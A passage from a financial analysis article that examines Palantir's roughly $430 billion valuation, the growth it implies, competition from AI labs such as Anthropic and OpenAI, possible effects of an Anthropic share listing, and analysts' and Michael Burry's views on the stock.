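Competition could also explain why contracts are getting shorter. A company that expects OpenAI or Anthropic to offer something better in a year has good reason to sign with Palantir for one year instead of five. Palantir would win the customer and report excellent revenue, but it would have to win the customer again at the end of 2027. The strong comparison quarter accounts for most of the fall in the growth rate, and shorter contracts probably account for much of the rest, but neither explanation rules out competition from the labs.

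### What does a price of $430 billion assume?

Palantir was worth about $430 billion when it reported these results, Gerut wrote. Its expected revenue for 2026 is $8.53 billion, so investors were paying about 50 times annual sales, and about 95 times annual earnings at the latest quarter's rate of profit. Prior (2026), in *Palantir (NASDAQ: PLTR) Posts 96% Revenue Growth*, gives similar multiples of 46 times sales and 96 times forward earnings for mid-November.

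A simple calculation shows how much growth that requires. If investors want a return of 10% a year, Palantir would have to be worth about $1.1 trillion after ten years. Suppose that by then it is a mature company whose shares sell for ten times revenue. At last quarter's profit margin of 49%, that would be about 20 times profit, a fairly ordinary price for a successful large company.

It would then need about $112 billion of revenue in 2036, 13 times as much as in 2026. That means growing by 29% a year for ten years. The $112 billion is about a quarter of the $453 billion that the research firm Gartner, quoted in the Miami Herald, expects the world to spend on AI software in 2026.

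This is possible. Palantir is growing three times as fast now, and if revenue grew by 60%, 40% and 30% over the next three years, the growth required over the following seven would fall to about 24% a year. But few companies of that size have managed that. The calculation also ignores the new shares Palantir gives its staff, which would raise the growth required.

Now suppose the labs take some of the new business. The table keeps the other assumptions and changes only the growth rate.

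| Growth per year | Revenue in 2027 | Revenue in 2036 | Value of Palantir today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | $11.0 billion | $112 billion | $430 billion |
| 25% | $10.7 billion | $79 billion | $306 billion |
| 20% | $10.2 billion | $53 billion | $204 billion |

In the second row, the labs take about one dollar in seven of the growth Palantir would otherwise have had. Revenue in 2027 is about 3% lower, which investors might not notice. Revenue still rises ninefold in ten years, but the company is worth 29% less today. If slower growth also made investors in 2036 pay eight times revenue instead of ten, the company would be worth 43% less today.

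The labs can therefore hurt Palantir's shareholders badly just by winning some of the projects that Palantir would have won next, even if it keeps all its existing customers.

Palantir's shares fell about 7% in May after it reported 85% growth, and by early August they had lost roughly 30% since the start of the year. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp celebrates 93% revenue growth as stock soars* (Fore, 2026) links the pressure on the shares to worries that businesses might replace Palantir with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The shares then jumped more than 14% in one evening after the second-quarter results. Such large swings within three months probably reflect changing opinions about Palantir's prospects more than changes in the prospects themselves.

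### Anthropic is bigger, and cheaper for its sales

In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, not much more than Palantir's. A year later, Anthropic's was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and Palantir's was $2.3 billion. Palantir's revenue nearly doubled, which is excellent for a software company, while revenue at Anthropic, one of its suppliers, grew twelvefold.

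Most of Anthropic's revenue is unrelated to Palantir. Companies pay Anthropic for programming tools and for tokens that they use in their own products, and some of the tokens reach customers through Palantir. Anthropic and Palantir could both grow quickly for years. The amount Anthropic can afford to spend on competing with Palantir matters more. Palantir's adjusted expenses were $887 million in the third quarter, or about 5% of Anthropic's revenue.

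Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, while Palantir made an operating profit of $1.1 billion. This difference is the main reason investors might pay more for a dollar of Palantir's sales than for a dollar of Anthropic's.

The gap is very large, though. Anthropic's last reported funding round before it applied to list its shares valued it at $965 billion, about 14 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Palantir's multiple, calculated the same way, is 46, which would value Anthropic at over $3 trillion. The comparison makes Anthropic look a little cheaper than it should, because its valuation dates from the spring and its revenue from the autumn, and buyers of its listed shares may have to pay much more.

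### Will investors sell Palantir to buy the labs?

Kahn's friend in finance suggested that big investors might sell Palantir's shares to raise money for OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Anthropic filed for a US listing on June 1. Its prospectus was public by the start of November, but later that month The Next Web still described the listing as upcoming. Anthropic's figures are a better basis for calculation than OpenAI's.

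As an illustration, suppose Anthropic sells $65 billion of shares, the amount it raised in its last funding round. Suppose also that investors pay for half with cash and new savings, and raise the other $32.5 billion by selling some of their shares in a group of technology companies worth $25 trillion. If they sell each company's shares in proportion to its market value, they would sell about $560 million of Palantir stock, or 0.13% of the company's value.

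The friend presumably meant that investors would single out Palantir because people also buy its shares to bet on AI. If a tenth of the selling fell on Palantir, investors would sell $3.25 billion of its shares, or about 0.8% of its market value. A share price can fall by more than the proportion of shares sold, but even if each dollar of selling cut Palantir's market value by five dollars, the shares would drop by about 4%, less than they fell the morning after the third-quarter results. An OpenAI listing of the same size would double these figures.

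More selling could follow. Index funds, which hold every company in an index such as the S&P 500, would have to buy Anthropic once it joined and sell a little of everything else. Employees and early investors usually have to wait some months before selling, so the supply of Anthropic shares for sale would keep growing. But all of this would affect every large technology company, not Palantir in particular.

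Palantir's share price gives the theory little support. The shares fell 14.4% in the week before June 11, while the S&P 500 fell 4.5%, but the timing doesn't fit a reaction to Anthropic's June 1 filing. Palantir lost only 5.5% over the month to June 11, so the shares must have risen by about 10% in the three weeks before the slump, a period that included the filing. Part of the slump also reflects the wider market's fall. *Palantir Just Had Its Best Growth Quarter Ever. Why Are Investors Selling?* (Jadeja, 2026) gives the stock a beta of 1.6, meaning that it typically moves 1.6 times as much as the market. On that basis, a fall of about 7% would have been normal, which leaves about half of the slump unexplained.

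The next few months fit the theory even less well. Palantir's shares rose 46% in the three months to October 5, while the S&P 500 rose 3.9%, according to *Palantir (NASDAQ: PLTR) Bulls Brush Off AI Lab Competition* (Scott, 2026). Palantir's shares peaked at $212.94 later that month. Investors already knew that Anthropic was going public, so anyone who expected others to sell Palantir had a strong reason to sell first.

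Palantir's shares had fallen back to $178.34 by November 2, and they dropped to about $169 before trading opened the next day. Anthropic's third-quarter figures appeared in a filing on November 2, the same day as Palantir's results. AI shares generally also did very badly that week. Alphabet had just had its worst day ever, and Intel had lost 29% in a week. Nobody could separate the effect of Anthropic's filing from the effects of Palantir's results and the wider fall in AI shares.

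The friend's argument is stronger without the claim about forced selling. Investors who want shares in a fast-growing AI software company have few choices until an AI lab goes public, and they may be paying extra for Palantir as a result. Once they can buy Anthropic shares, Palantir's price of 46 times sales may be harder to justify next to Anthropic's 14. That could lower Palantir's share price permanently, whereas the effect of a single large share sale would probably fade.

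### Bulls and bears

Wall Street was mostly optimistic about Palantir even during the June slump, when five firms, including Citi and Bank of America, had price targets between $220 and $255, all above the October peak. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St., which published Jadeja's article, rated the shares a buy in November with a target of $209.79 and "90%" confidence. Its formula gives 30% of the weight to other analysts' targets and 20% to a figure identical to the current share price, so the target is only partly independent.

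MarketWatch reported that Ryan Lee of the fund company Direxion thought Palantir was "priced to perfection" before its November results, but praised its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and equipment. Free cash flow had more than doubled in a year to $1.2 billion, but it was no higher than in the second quarter, when revenue was a sixth lower.

Scott's October article deals most directly with the labs. It says that Palantir's managers had acknowledged the labs as a new class of competitor. This goes further than the call it relies on, where Taylor said only that a long-predicted "abrupt market shift in LLMs" had arrived, and argued that it was sending customers to Palantir. But the managers did describe the contest with a lab, so they plainly regard the labs as rivals for some work. Scott also cites a report in The Information that worries about intellectual property had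 led Palantir and other technology companies to consider restricting or ending their use of the labs' most advanced models.

Scott suggested watching for a slowdown in American commercial revenue large enough to put the full-year forecast in doubt. By that test, the labs did no visible damage in the third quarter, because growth slipped by only one percentage point and Palantir raised its forecast. Contract value, which worries DiPalma, is the better early warning, since a lost deal shows up there first. Shareholders have reason to want an early warning, because Palantir's shares fell 63.8% from their peak in the 2022 downturn even though its revenue grew by about a quarter that year.

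Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, is the best-known investor to bet against Palantir. At the end of September 2025, his fund, Scion Asset Management, held put options on 5 million Palantir shares, according to its filing with the securities regulator. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls. News reports valued the bet at $912 million, which was the value of the shares the options covered. Burry said the options had cost only $9.2 million and gave the right to sell at $50 a share in 2027.

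The shares would have to fall 72% from their price on November 2, 2026 before that right was worth using, although Burry could have sold the options at a profit after a smaller drop. The options were a cheap bet on a crash, and the filing doesn't explain the reason for it. An investor could make the same bet because of the threat from the labs, or because 50 times sales is a very high price for any company.
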